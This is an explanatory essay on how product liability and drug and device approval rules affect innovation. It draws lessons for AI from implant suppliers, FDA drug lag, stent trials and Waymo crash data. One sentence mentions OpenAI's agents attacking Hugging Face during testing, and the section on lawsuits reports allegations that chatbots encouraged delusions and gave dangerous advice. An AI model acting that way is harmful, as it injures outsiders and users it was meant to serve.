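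In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied how this affected other implants, such as artificial hips and heart valves. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. DuPont followed in January 1993, blaming "unpredictable and excessive costs" in a letter to customers that Galasso and Luo reproduce. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

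A simple model explains why they left. A supplier with no production costs sells its material at a price *p*, and a fraction 1 − *p* of implant makers buy it. Each unit sold brings an expected legal loss of *l*, so the supplier's profit from implants is

(*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*)

The supplier's most profitable price is (1 + *l*)/2. Without legal risk, the price is 0.5 and half the implant makers buy. If *l* is 0.5, the price rises to 0.75 and a quarter buy. When *l* reaches 1, no price both covers the loss and attracts a buyer, so the supplier leaves. If its other markets are worth 99 times as much as the implant market, leaving costs it 1 percent of its profit. The implant makers lose a material they need, but the supplier has almost as much reason as before to invent new polymers.

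Galasso and Luo measured the damage by comparing patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. This difference-in-differences design measures how much more one group changed than the other after an event, which removes the effects of anything that influenced all devices alike. They left out jaw and breast implants because those devices had themselves caused the alarm.

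In the 2019 draft of the study, the average category of non-implant devices produced 2.06 patents a year after 1990. Implant categories had produced 0.52 fewer a year before the lawsuits, so they would have been expected to produce 1.54. They produced 0.56 fewer than that, a shortfall of 36 percent. The two groups had followed similar paths before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers left. Implant patenting by American inventors also fell relative to that of foreign inventors, who could more easily buy materials abroad. Patenting of the polymers did not fall significantly, even at DuPont.

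Some of the missing inventions were important, since the patents that later inventors cited most also became rarer. Galasso and Luo estimate that the forgone benefits for four common types of implant were between $4.1 billion and $11.9 billion a year, depending on how widely hospitals would have used the missing devices. These estimates only partly allow for injuries that the devices might have caused.

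### Whether AI developers are in DuPont's position

Galasso and Luo think the same thing could happen in AI, where a few large companies supply many small ones and the harms are hard to predict. Suppose a start-up sells a diagnostic tool that runs on another company's general-purpose model. If the tool injures patients and the start-up goes bankrupt, the patients will seek compensation from the model's developer, as Vitek's patients did from DuPont.

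But an AI developer has more to lose by leaving medicine, which could become a large market for it. Implants brought polymer suppliers only a tiny fraction of what they earned from cars and textiles. Leaving would also protect an AI developer less. DuPont could end its involvement with implants by no longer selling to their makers, but people will keep asking a general chatbot about their symptoms even if its developer doesn't sell to hospitals.

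An AI developer also has more alternatives to withdrawal than a polymer maker had. A polymer maker could not easily charge implant makers more, because they could buy the same material from a wholesaler. An AI developer controls who uses its model, so it can charge medical customers more or require them to carry insurance. If it withdrew, a start-up might switch to a model with published weights, though perhaps a worse one. Withdrawal seems most likely for a specialised use that earns the developer little and could injure many people. No leading AI developer is publicly known to have sent customers a letter like DuPont's.

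### Suits against the maker

DuPont had not designed the implants, so taking greater care would have done little to prevent the suits. A company that designs the product can respond by making it safer. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) follows 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and examines mass litigation, in which US federal courts handle hundreds or thousands of suits over the same device together.

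In device categories where they were sued, companies applied to launch at least one new device in 37 percent of the years without active litigation. During litigation, that share fell by about 40 percent, to roughly 22 percent. Other companies selling the same type of device also slowed down, by about half as much, so a lawsuit against one company does seem to deter its rivals. But the effect was limited to the type of device in the suit. For example, a suit over one kind of hip implant did not reduce launches of other kinds, either by the defendant or by other companies.

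Such litigation is also rare. In Galasso and Luo's data, suits were active in only 0.4 percent of the combinations of company, device category and year. By a rough calculation from their figures, the direct effect on defendants removed about one in 200 of the occasions when a company would have launched a device.

A device that has problems can both attract lawsuits and make its maker hesitate, so cause and effect are hard to separate. When Galasso and Luo allowed for trends within very narrow groups of similar devices from the same company, the estimated effect was half as large and only weakly significant. Two other tests, based on regulatory changes that made lawsuits more or less likely, gave larger estimates than the original.

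Litigation took about seven years on average, and product launches recovered only around the second year after it ended. Companies resumed launches after the suits ended whether the suits had been short or long, so they probably did not need all that time to design something safer. Because plaintiffs can sometimes use a redesign as evidence that the old device was defective, a company with a safer version ready may keep it off the market until the case is over.

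### Less innovation or different innovation

The defendants launched fewer devices, but their patenting did not slow during litigation, and more of it concerned safety. The devices they launched during and after the suits led to fewer reports of injury and death, and injuries and deaths made up a smaller share of all problems reported. Galasso and Luo had no figures on how often doctors used each device, so some of the improvement could reflect fewer patients receiving the devices, or doctors not using a suspect type of device on the sickest patients.

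Fewer launches can be better for society if the remaining products are safe enough. Suppose a company would have launched ten devices, each with $50 million in benefits. After a lawsuit it launches six, each with the same benefits and only $5 million in harm. The six have a net benefit of $270 million. The original ten would have had a larger net benefit only if each caused less than $23 million in harm. The number of launches alone therefore cannot show whether liability suppressed useful products.

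The threat of a lawsuit can even encourage invention. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research. Galasso and Luo, in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that laws limiting the liability of healthcare providers were associated with significantly less patenting of medical devices. A likely reason is that doctors who fear malpractice suits want equipment that prevents mistakes. Protecting hospitals from lawsuits could therefore reduce demand for AI that catches tumours a radiologist would miss.

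### Lawsuits over AI

Eight US states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. The states' main charge is that the company called ChatGPT safe when it was not, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also mention poor tax advice. The company also faces dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Most of these claims have yet to reach a verdict.

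*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that US courts are treating chatbots as products. Developers probably can't rely on Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. How much a developer must foresee is less clear. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that some senators want to go further and impose civil and criminal liability on companies that make or use advanced AI.

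The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person will have to show that an AI system was defective and caused the injury, but not that its maker was careless. Under existing law, a Munich court barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers that had appeared in its AI search summaries. Techdirt reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) says the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

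#### What developers have changed

The clearest withdrawal so far came from Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. In November 2025, while bereaved families were suing it, the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with them. It later settled, as Stan (2026) notes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. OpenAI instead redesigned its product, introducing ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 with stricter safeguards and parental controls. Both companies also faced pressure from regulators and the public, so lawsuits may not have been the main cause. But each change was limited to the age group at the centre of the complaints, much as the slowdown in medical devices was limited to the types of device in dispute.

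OpenAI's launches, meanwhile, show no sign that fear of liability is keeping it out of medicine. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records. Six months later a Florida pastor sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

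Liability may change what companies say more than what they release. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to discourage public warnings about AI, because a warning can serve as evidence that the company foresaw the harm. Evidence from medical devices gives this prediction some support. For twenty years the US regulator let some device companies report injuries and malfunctions through a system that the public could not search. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely, while reports in the closed system did not.

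A company that has already paid a settlement may want its rivals to face the same costs, so safeguards can spread even to companies that don't fear being sued. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over child safety in August 2026, it quickly urged competitors to adopt similar measures.

### Doctors and hospitals

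Doctors say liability worries them, but many use AI anyway. In surveys by the American Medical Association, large majorities of doctors wanted assurance that they would not be liable for an AI model's errors. The share who used AI in their practice rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2024. Much of this use was for notes and other paperwork, so fear of liability could still be slowing the use of AI for diagnosis and treatment, where a mistake is more likely to injure someone.

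Their fear may be partly misplaced. In an experiment published in 2021 by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended the standard treatment, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the doctor. The participants were volunteers reading short scenarios, and real judges may be less welcoming to new technology. In an earlier experiment by Viscusi, which Galasso and Luo cite, judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average.

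Surveys and hypothetical cases cannot show how many hospitals have turned down a useful AI tool for fear of being sued. A stronger test would take states that changed their malpractice laws and compare hospitals' use of such tools before and after the change with the trend over the same period in other states.

### Remedies and their costs

Liability is most likely to suppress a useful product when a company cannot reduce its legal bill by taking more care. DuPont was in that position. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from lawsuits if their material was not itself defective and they took no part in designing, testing or making the implant. Implant patenting caught up with that of other devices four or five years later. Galasso and Luo do not attribute the recovery entirely to the law, because implant makers had also found other suppliers and offered better contracts.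 Patenting never rose above its earlier trend to make up for the shortfall, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed.

This safe harbour can leave injured patients uncompensated when the implant maker is bankrupt. It would also suit AI less well, because a model that invents a test result is itself faulty, unlike DuPont's plastic, and its developer is often the company best able to fix it. A narrower rule could protect a developer only when a customer had altered the model or ignored its stated limits.

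Regulatory approval can also protect manufacturers from liability. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that patients could not use state law to challenge the design of a device that had passed the regulator's strictest review. Lawsuits over such devices fell, and the remaining ones were no longer associated with fewer product launches. But patients lose a remedy if the regulator overlooks a flaw. The ruling would not protect the makers of most medical AI, which enters the US market through a lighter review that only requires a product to be similar to an existing device.

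Caps on damages could help the hypothetical diagnostic tool by reducing its developer's expected liability. But they also remove the financial reason to prevent harm above the cap, which is the same problem that arises when a company is too poor to pay. For a frontier model that could cause a catastrophe, a cap would further reduce the already small share of the harm that its developer would have to pay for.

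Vaccines are the best-known case for no-fault compensation. In the 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping-cough vaccine helped drive two of its three American makers out of the market. A 1986 law limited makers' liability and set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays injured people without proof of fault. Officials can list a vaccine's known injuries and how soon they appear, but it would be hard to write such a list for a chatbot that people consult about their health, taxes and marriages. A similar tax on AI developers would also charge careful and careless ones the same rate, unless the fund adjusted it for each developer's safety record.

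Insurers can charge careless developers more. Insurance also replaces an unpredictable loss with a regular premium, though small companies may struggle to pay it. After Vitek's collapse, many of the remaining polymer suppliers demanded proof of insurance from implant makers, and patenting fell least among the six largest patent holders.

Faster trials would shorten the delay without removing liability. Galasso and Luo suggest a fixed timetable for mass litigation because launches recover only after the litigation ends, but this would give plaintiffs less time to gather evidence. Courts could also stop plaintiffs from using a redesign as proof that the earlier version was defective. US states now differ on whether to allow such evidence. Excluding it would matter even more for AI than for hip implants, because developers often change a model several times a year.

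## What delays in drug approval show, and where the comparison fails

Lawsuits come after a product has hurt someone, whereas approval rules keep it off the market until a regulator is satisfied. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines and medical devices. Economists have argued for fifty years about how many people die while it decides, and they call the delay in getting new medicines to patients the drug lag.

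When the FDA approves a harmful drug, injured patients and grieving families can testify against the agency. People also die when it delays a good drug, but their families rarely learn that a treatment was awaiting approval. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman 1977) quotes Alexander Schmidt, who had recently led the FDA and could find no case in which Congress had held a hearing on the agency's failure to approve a drug. He said hearings attacking its approvals were too frequent to count. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to demand more tests than patients' interests justify.

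Regulators can also face pressure to approve drugs faster. Drug companies lose sales while they wait, so they lobby, and patients who know what they are missing can do the same. AIDS activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and the agency made experimental drugs slightly easier to get, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*. Seidman adds that neglecting victims nobody can identify sometimes leads to too little caution, as when people spend almost anything to rescue a trapped miner but little on mine safety. A chatbot that gives slightly bad advice to millions could harm people who never find out, and a regulator might neglect them too.

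The drug-lag argument is about delays caused by regulators, which would affect even a company with no rivals. It can show that requiring approval delays useful products, but it is no evidence that competition delays them.

### The 1962 law and the gap with Britain

Under a 1938 law, a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell it after 60 days unless the agency objected. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had held up the drug's approval, but American doctors had already received 2.5 million tablets for loosely supervised experiments. The new law required companies to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked, to get permission before testing it on people, and to wait for explicit approval before selling it.

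The burden of drug approval grew quickly. The drug maker Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one product in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the average review lengthened from seven months in 1962 to 30 months in 1967.

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973). He found that nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States between 1962 and 1971. Among drugs that reached both countries, the United States had been about six months ahead until 1965, but from 1966 to 1971 Britain led by 15 months on average. He then examined many of the drugs individually and concluded that Britain had gained more from them than it lost through side effects.

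The law was only one cause of the delays. Wardell later wrote, in *Rx: More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, that the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973. FDA staff told Seidman that for part of that time a single official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs, had been able to block heart medicines. In 1973 the agency denied that Americans were missing any valuable drug, but it withdrew the denial the next year.

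The lag has since reversed. *The drug lag*, a comparison of the two countries, found that it was still 1.9 years in the mid-1980s. Between 2018 and 2023, the FDA was more than six months ahead of the European Medicines Agency for 57 percent of new medicines, and more than six months behind for 11 percent (Batscheider, Shlaen and colleagues 2025, *PP70 Comparison Of Approval Dates Of New Substances*). This is partly because companies now usually apply in the United States first (Swissmedic 2026, *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products*). The FDA also decides faster, with a median approval time of 356 days in 2024, compared with 430 in Europe (Al-Faruque 2025, *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times for new drugs*).

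A 1992 US law let the FDA collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting performance goals, and approval times fell. Companies must still prove that their drugs work, so a demanding standard need not mean a long wait.

### How Peltzman measured the loss

The economist Sam Peltzman made the first full estimate of what patients lost because of the 1962 law. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) summarises his method. Peltzman estimated from earlier market trends that companies would have launched 41 new drugs a year without the law, compared with the 16 a year they did launch.

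Fewer launches would be no loss if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had misled doctors, demand for a new drug would have dropped as they learned the truth. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, so he estimated that keeping useless drugs off the market saved only about $100 million a year.

He valued the missing drugs using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. He estimated the loss from fewer drugs and less information at $300–400 million a year, and the loss from weaker competition at another $50 million. He put the net cost at $250–350 million a year, which he compared to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

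Critics disputed nearly every step of the argument. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer 1985) notes that the decline in new drugs began months before the law and also occurred abroad, perhaps because thalidomide had made companies more careful. Peltzman had a partial answer, since American launches had fallen by 54 percent relative to British ones. The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed fairly stable. Peltzman called its criteria for importance subjective and said an unpublished version of its list showed a significant change.

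Peltzman's use of sales to measure a drug's value is harder to defend. Patients rely on doctors to choose for them, and worthless patent medicines once sold extremely well. At a hostile Senate hearing in 1973, he declined to name one valuable drug that Americans lacked, saying he was no pharmacologist and his estimate included drugs nobody had developed. The fall in launches is well documented, but the dollar figure depends on assuming that doctors' purchases reflect what drugs are worth.

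### Counting the lives lost

Campaigners prefer to count deaths, usually by multiplying the yearly deaths from a condition by the share a drug would prevent and by the length of the delay. For streptokinase, which dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute started with 700,000 hospital patients a year, 9 percent of whom died there. The drug cut those deaths by 18 percent, which would save about 11,000 lives a year. The FDA took two years to approve it for injection into a vein, which brings the total to 22,000 deaths.

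The same method gives 8,000 to 15,000 deaths for misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers caused by painkillers. Those ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year, the drug was reportedly 94 percent effective, and the review lasted nine and a half months.

Both totals assume that every patient who could benefit would have taken the drug. The institute concedes that use grows slowly, but replies that any level of use would have come nine and a half months sooner without the review. This reply accounts for slow growth, because moving the whole growth curve earlier gains the length of the delay multiplied by the final level of use, but it does not account for the many patients who never take the drug. If only half of heart-attack patients ever received streptokinase, the total would fall to 11,000. The calculation also assumes that the FDA could have safely approved the drug on the day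 the application arrived.

The estimated death toll can depend even more on the date from which the delay is counted. In 1981 the FDA approved timolol, one of the heart drugs called beta-blockers, for preventing second heart attacks, and estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. Gieringer counts a seven-year delay from the first clinical evidence in 1974 and estimates 45,000 to 70,000 deaths. Counting from the publication of the timolol study, seven months before approval, gives 4,000 to 5,800. Doctors could also have prescribed another beta-blocker, on sale since 1968, though the FDA had not approved it for this purpose. In 2000, researchers still expected wider prescribing of beta-blockers to save thousands of lives (UCSF's *Wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could save thousands of lives*).

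Practolol, another beta-blocker, shows why the harms belong in the same calculation. Wardell thought it could save 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it properly, but it led to about 1,000 injury claims in Britain. Estimates of deaths from acting too soon can be just as alarming. Hawkes (2013), in *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths*, reports an estimate that up to 10,000 people in the United Kingdom may have died because of a guideline that recommended beta-blockers during surgery. The guideline relied heavily on a discredited researcher's trial. Researchers reached that figure by assuming that doctors followed the guideline faithfully and that the drugs raised the risk of death by 27 percent. One of them said there was no reliable way to know the true number, according to a *New England Journal of Medicine* blog.

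Gieringer's broadest estimate is that FDA delays cause between 21,000 and 120,000 American deaths per decade. He estimated that drugs introduced since 1950 had each year lowered the death rate by roughly two to four deaths per 100,000 people. If every improvement came a year late, 32,000 to 76,000 more people would die in a decade. He scaled these figures to reviews of eight to 19 months to reach his estimate.

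Gieringer says his estimate of how much drugs reduced deaths is partly guesswork, based on death statistics and talks with medical experts. Most of the lives in his calculation were saved by drugs approved before 1962, when delays were short. The estimate also omits non-fatal illness and drugs that companies never developed, so it could be too low as well as too high. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes a recent article that still blames the 1962 law for six decades of lost lives.

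### How strict a test should be

Regulators cannot decide how strict to be from the number of lives lost to delay alone, because a looser test would also let in more bad drugs. They usually accept a 2.5 percent chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial by luck. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) weigh the harm of approving bad drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones for 25 leading causes of death in the United States, and calculate the chance that would minimize expected harm.

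In their model, a drug either works or has only side effects, and the two are equally likely before the trial. Approving a useless drug costs each patient *c*₁, and rejecting a working one costs each patient *c*₂, on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. From national health statistics, they set *c*₁ at 0.07 for every drug. They set *c*₂ equal to the severity of the disease:

(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

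Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71. Prostate cancer, which doctors can treat much better, scores 0.05. If *p* is the chance, given the trial's results, that the drug works, approval does more good than harm when

*pc*₂ > (1 − *p*)*c*₁

or when *p* is above *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). The required chance is 9 percent for pancreatic cancer and 58 percent for prostate cancer.

The regulator also chooses the size of the trial. A larger one makes both errors rarer, but it exposes more people to a drug that may be useless and delays one that may work. Suppose *N* people have the disease and each half of the trial has *n* patients. Let *α* be the chance that a useless drug passes and *β* the chance that a working one fails. The expected harm is then

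½(*Nc*₁*α* + *nc*₁) + ½(*Nc*₂*β* + *γnNc*₂)

where *γ* is the share of a working drug's benefit that is lost through delay for each extra patient in each half. Montazerhodjat and Lo set it at 0.004 percent, so a trial with 1,000 patients in each half sacrifices 4 percent of the benefit. The values of *n* and *α* that minimise the harm vary widely:

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
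|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5 percent limit on false positives is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. A revised version by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), also called *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, gives optimal limits of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

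The exact thresholds depend on debatable assumptions. If the estimated chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works were 60 percent before the trial instead of 50, the best threshold would rise from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. The model also counts the full burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting a working drug, as if the drug would have cured patients. If the drug removed only a tenth of that burden, *c*₂ would be about 0.07, which is the severity of one type of viral pneumonia that also affects few people and has a best threshold of 4.5 percent. So a very loose test suits a drug that greatly helps dying patients, but not every drug for a deadly disease.

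The right amount of caution still depends on what people lose by waiting, so an AI tool that finds a deadly cancer radiologists usually miss should face an easier test than one that helps them do slightly better at a task they already do well.

### Testing and deregulating medical devices

Europe and the United States have tested medical devices differently, so researchers can see what stricter testing achieves. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used data from 2004 to 2013 on stents, small mesh tubes that hold a heart artery open. A company selling in the European Union only had to show that a stent was safe. The FDA also required proof that it worked, which often meant a large randomised trial.

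European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But only 20 percent of the stents sold only in Europe had a published trial, compared with 85 percent of those the FDA approved.

Grennan and Town examined whether the extra trials were useful by looking at how European doctors used stents that were undergoing American trials. Use of these stents became steadier and increased over time, as expected if doctors were learning from the results. Other stents showed neither change. Doctors learned practically nothing from ordinary use, since nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's later health. Europeans therefore benefited from information produced by trials that companies ran to enter the American market.

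Grennan and Town then estimated how much testing would maximise total surplus, meaning the gains to patients and companies after costs. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from that optimum. Europe could have increased total surplus by 5 to 8 percent by requiring at least six more months of trials. If doctors could learn as much from monitoring after approval as from trials, at no extra cost, the gain could reach 19 percent. These figures cover one type of device, and Grennan and Town warn against applying them to all devices. They also treat the supply of inventions as fixed, so their estimates omit any stents that companies never developed because testing was too expensive.

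In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) measures this missing effect by studying established types of device for which the FDA relaxed its rules. Companies, especially smaller and less experienced ones, produced more and better inventions. New firms entered, and the prices of medical procedures fell. Severe injuries and malfunctions did not increase, and they fell for mature technologies and where companies faced more liability.

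Some of the results are disputed. A Cato Institute brief on an earlier version of the study reported a 200 percent rise in patent filings after the FDA moved devices from its strictest class to the middle one, but also an increase in some kinds of adverse events. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, points out that new devices rose by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5, so a small number of launches produces a large percentage gain. He also reads the evidence on injuries as mixed and noisy, and finds little change in prices.

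The two studies can be reconciled because they examined different kinds of device. Grennan and Town studied high-risk devices in a fast-changing field, while Rogers studied devices whose risks the FDA already understood well enough to relax its rules. In slides presenting the work, Rogers accepts that the case for testing before sale is compelling for risky, radically new technology but says the benefit is less clear for established products. By that reasoning, a first-of-its-kind AI diagnostic tool would need thorough trials, while the twentieth similar tool might not. The first tool would also face the longer approval that Stern found for other new devices.

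### AI products that regulation has delayed

The clearest delays in consumer AI come from the EU, though safety testing was not the cause:

| Product | First launch elsewhere | EU launch | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Ireland's privacy regulator said Google had not given it enough information |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Apple blamed an EU competition law, the Digital Markets Act |
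| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Ireland's privacy regulator had asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts |

Italy's privacy authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, citing its use of personal data and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks and restored the service after making changes.

Unlike a drug trial, none of these delays produced evidence of whether the product worked or injured people. They may have protected privacy or competition, which also matter. The companies all had an interest in blaming the rules, so their explanations should be treated with some caution. Apple, for example, added French, German and several other languages in the same update that brought its features to European iPhones, so many Europeans would have had little use for an earlier launch.

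Medical AI is a closer parallel. IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, received European certification in 2013 but FDA authorisation only in April 2018. The FDA wanted evidence that it could work without a specialist checking each result, so its developer tested it on 900 people at ten clinics in 2017. The final review took about three months, so most of the five-year gap came before the application. The developer also changed the software substantially during that time.

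The pattern seems to extend beyond one product. Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger (2021), in *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices in the USA and Europe*, found 124 AI devices approved in both markets, 80 of which came to Europe first. A later approval does not show that patients lost anything, because the extra time may have gone into discovering a fault. Delay can also come from waiting in a queue, as with generic drugs. Mulligan reports that in 2015 the median generic waited 42 months for approval, although patients had already used the original medicine for years.

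### Where AI resembles medicine

Most drugs harm only the people who take them, so a dying patient who accepts a dangerous treatment bears the risk and gets any benefit. Gieringer would let patients make that choice themselves, with warnings on unapproved drugs. This approach could suit an AI tool that helps an informed adult manage a disease, but it cannot justify releasing a model that helps criminals attack people who never agreed to the risk. In the pancreatic cancer example, if a useless product also caused 0.7 of harm to outsiders per user, the required chance that it works would rise from 9 to 52 percent.

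In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, harm and benefit both grow in proportion to the number of patients, so for common diseases the best threshold hardly depends on how many people have the disease. But an AI fault can appear everywhere at once, since one update changes the product for all its users. If every hospital in a region relies on the same triage software, a failure could leave none of them able to take the others' patients. The harm would then grow faster than the number of users, so a widely used system would need a stricter test than the same system in one hospital.

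AI can be safer than medicine when it is easier to recall. A developer can switch off a hosted diagnostic tool within minutes, whereas a surgeon cannot easily remove thousands of faulty stents. Recall only helps if someone notices the fault, but a hospital could provide the monitoring that European stents lacked by comparing the tool's reports with later diagnoses. A developer could then reasonably start with a shorter trial and a few hospitals. This argument does not apply once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can no longer recall every copy.

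Controlled trials work well for products with one measurable purpose. Researchers can give a scan-reading tool to some clinics and not to others, then count missed tumours. Such trials are harder to run on a general chatbot, because it has thousands of uses and its developer may replace the model before a year-long trial ends. A drug trial exposes volunteers whom doctors can watch and treat, but testing the most dangerous frontier models can harm outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

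Someone also has to pay for the evidence. Grennan and Town cite an industry estimate of $1.6 million for each month of a device trial. A drug company can recover such costs because patents and rules on the use of its trial data keep copies off the market for years. AI developers often have weaker protection, so compulsory trials could give them more reason to free-ride on rivals' trials, unless the government shared the cost or gave the first developer a period of exclusive sales.

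The comparison with drugs is strongest for hosted medical tools with a single purpose, a measurable result and harm that falls mainly on patients. It is weaker for tutoring systems and general health chatbots, because their developers can run trials on particular uses but not on everything people ask. For an office assistant that drafts routine letters, drug-style approval would probably be a greater burden than the mistakes it prevented. For a frontier model that could help cause a catastrophe, the harms of delay still need to be weighed against those of release, but evidence from past medicines doesn't show how likely a disaster is.

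## How much is lost when useful AI arrives later

Campaigners who count the deaths caused by drug delays multiply a yearly benefit by the length of the delay. A fuller count of forgone benefits is

monthly benefit × months of delay − benefits made up later − harm avoided

The monthly benefit should be what the product could have achieved during the delay, given how many cars, hospitals or laboratories were ready to use it. How much users can make up later depends on what the product does. A company that gets an AI programmer three months late can still write the software it had planned, but loses three months' use of it. A patient who dies during those three months gains nothing from the later release. The harm avoided by waiting includes damage the product would have done during the delay, and later damage from faults that its developer used the extra time to fix.

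Suppose a tool would do $10 million of good a month and arrives six months late. Users miss $60 million of benefits during the delay but recover $24 million of that later. The extra testing also prevents $15 million of harm, so the net loss is $21 million. If the tool's entire benefit came from preventing deaths, users could recover none of the $60 million, and the net loss would be $45 million.

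### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis provide unusually good data because they can be compared with people doing the same job on the same streets. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, while human drivers would have been in 3.77. That is 82 percent fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over that distance.

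The estimate is the company's own, but independent researchers have reached a similar figure. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (*Rise of the machines*, 2026) studied crash reports that driverless-car companies filed with the US government between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read each account and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by IIHS, the insurer-funded institute that ran the study, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The mileage figures still came from Waymo, and deciding which crashes to keep took some judgement.

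The results for individual cities agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 percent fewer reportable crashes, whereas Waymo estimates 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The gap is partly because the two count different kinds of crash. Waymo also gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most and where people crash more often. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, so it may have understated how often people would crash on Waymo's routes.

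#### What one month of expansion is worth

Waymo (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles at the end of March, and it drove about 17 million miles a month that spring. Suppose it had been ready to double its mileage and a new rule delayed the expansion by a month. At Waymo's crash rates, driving those additional 17 million miles would have prevented about 53 injury crashes, including three or four that would have killed or seriously injured someone.

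That is probably close to an upper limit. Waymo raises the human crash rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that police are thought to miss nationally, and the share may be smaller in its cities. Some of its miles also don't replace human driving, because taxis travel empty between passengers and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. If *M* is the number of miles in millions, *f* the share that replaces human driving, *h* the human crash rate and *w* Waymo's rate, the number of injury crashes prevented is

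*M*(*fh* − *w*)

| Assumptions | Injury crashes prevented by 17 million miles |
|---|---|
| Waymo's rates; every mile replaces a human-driven one | 53 |
| No allowance for unreported human crashes | 32 |
| Waymo's rates; half the miles replace human driving | 21 |
| No allowance, and half the miles | 10 |

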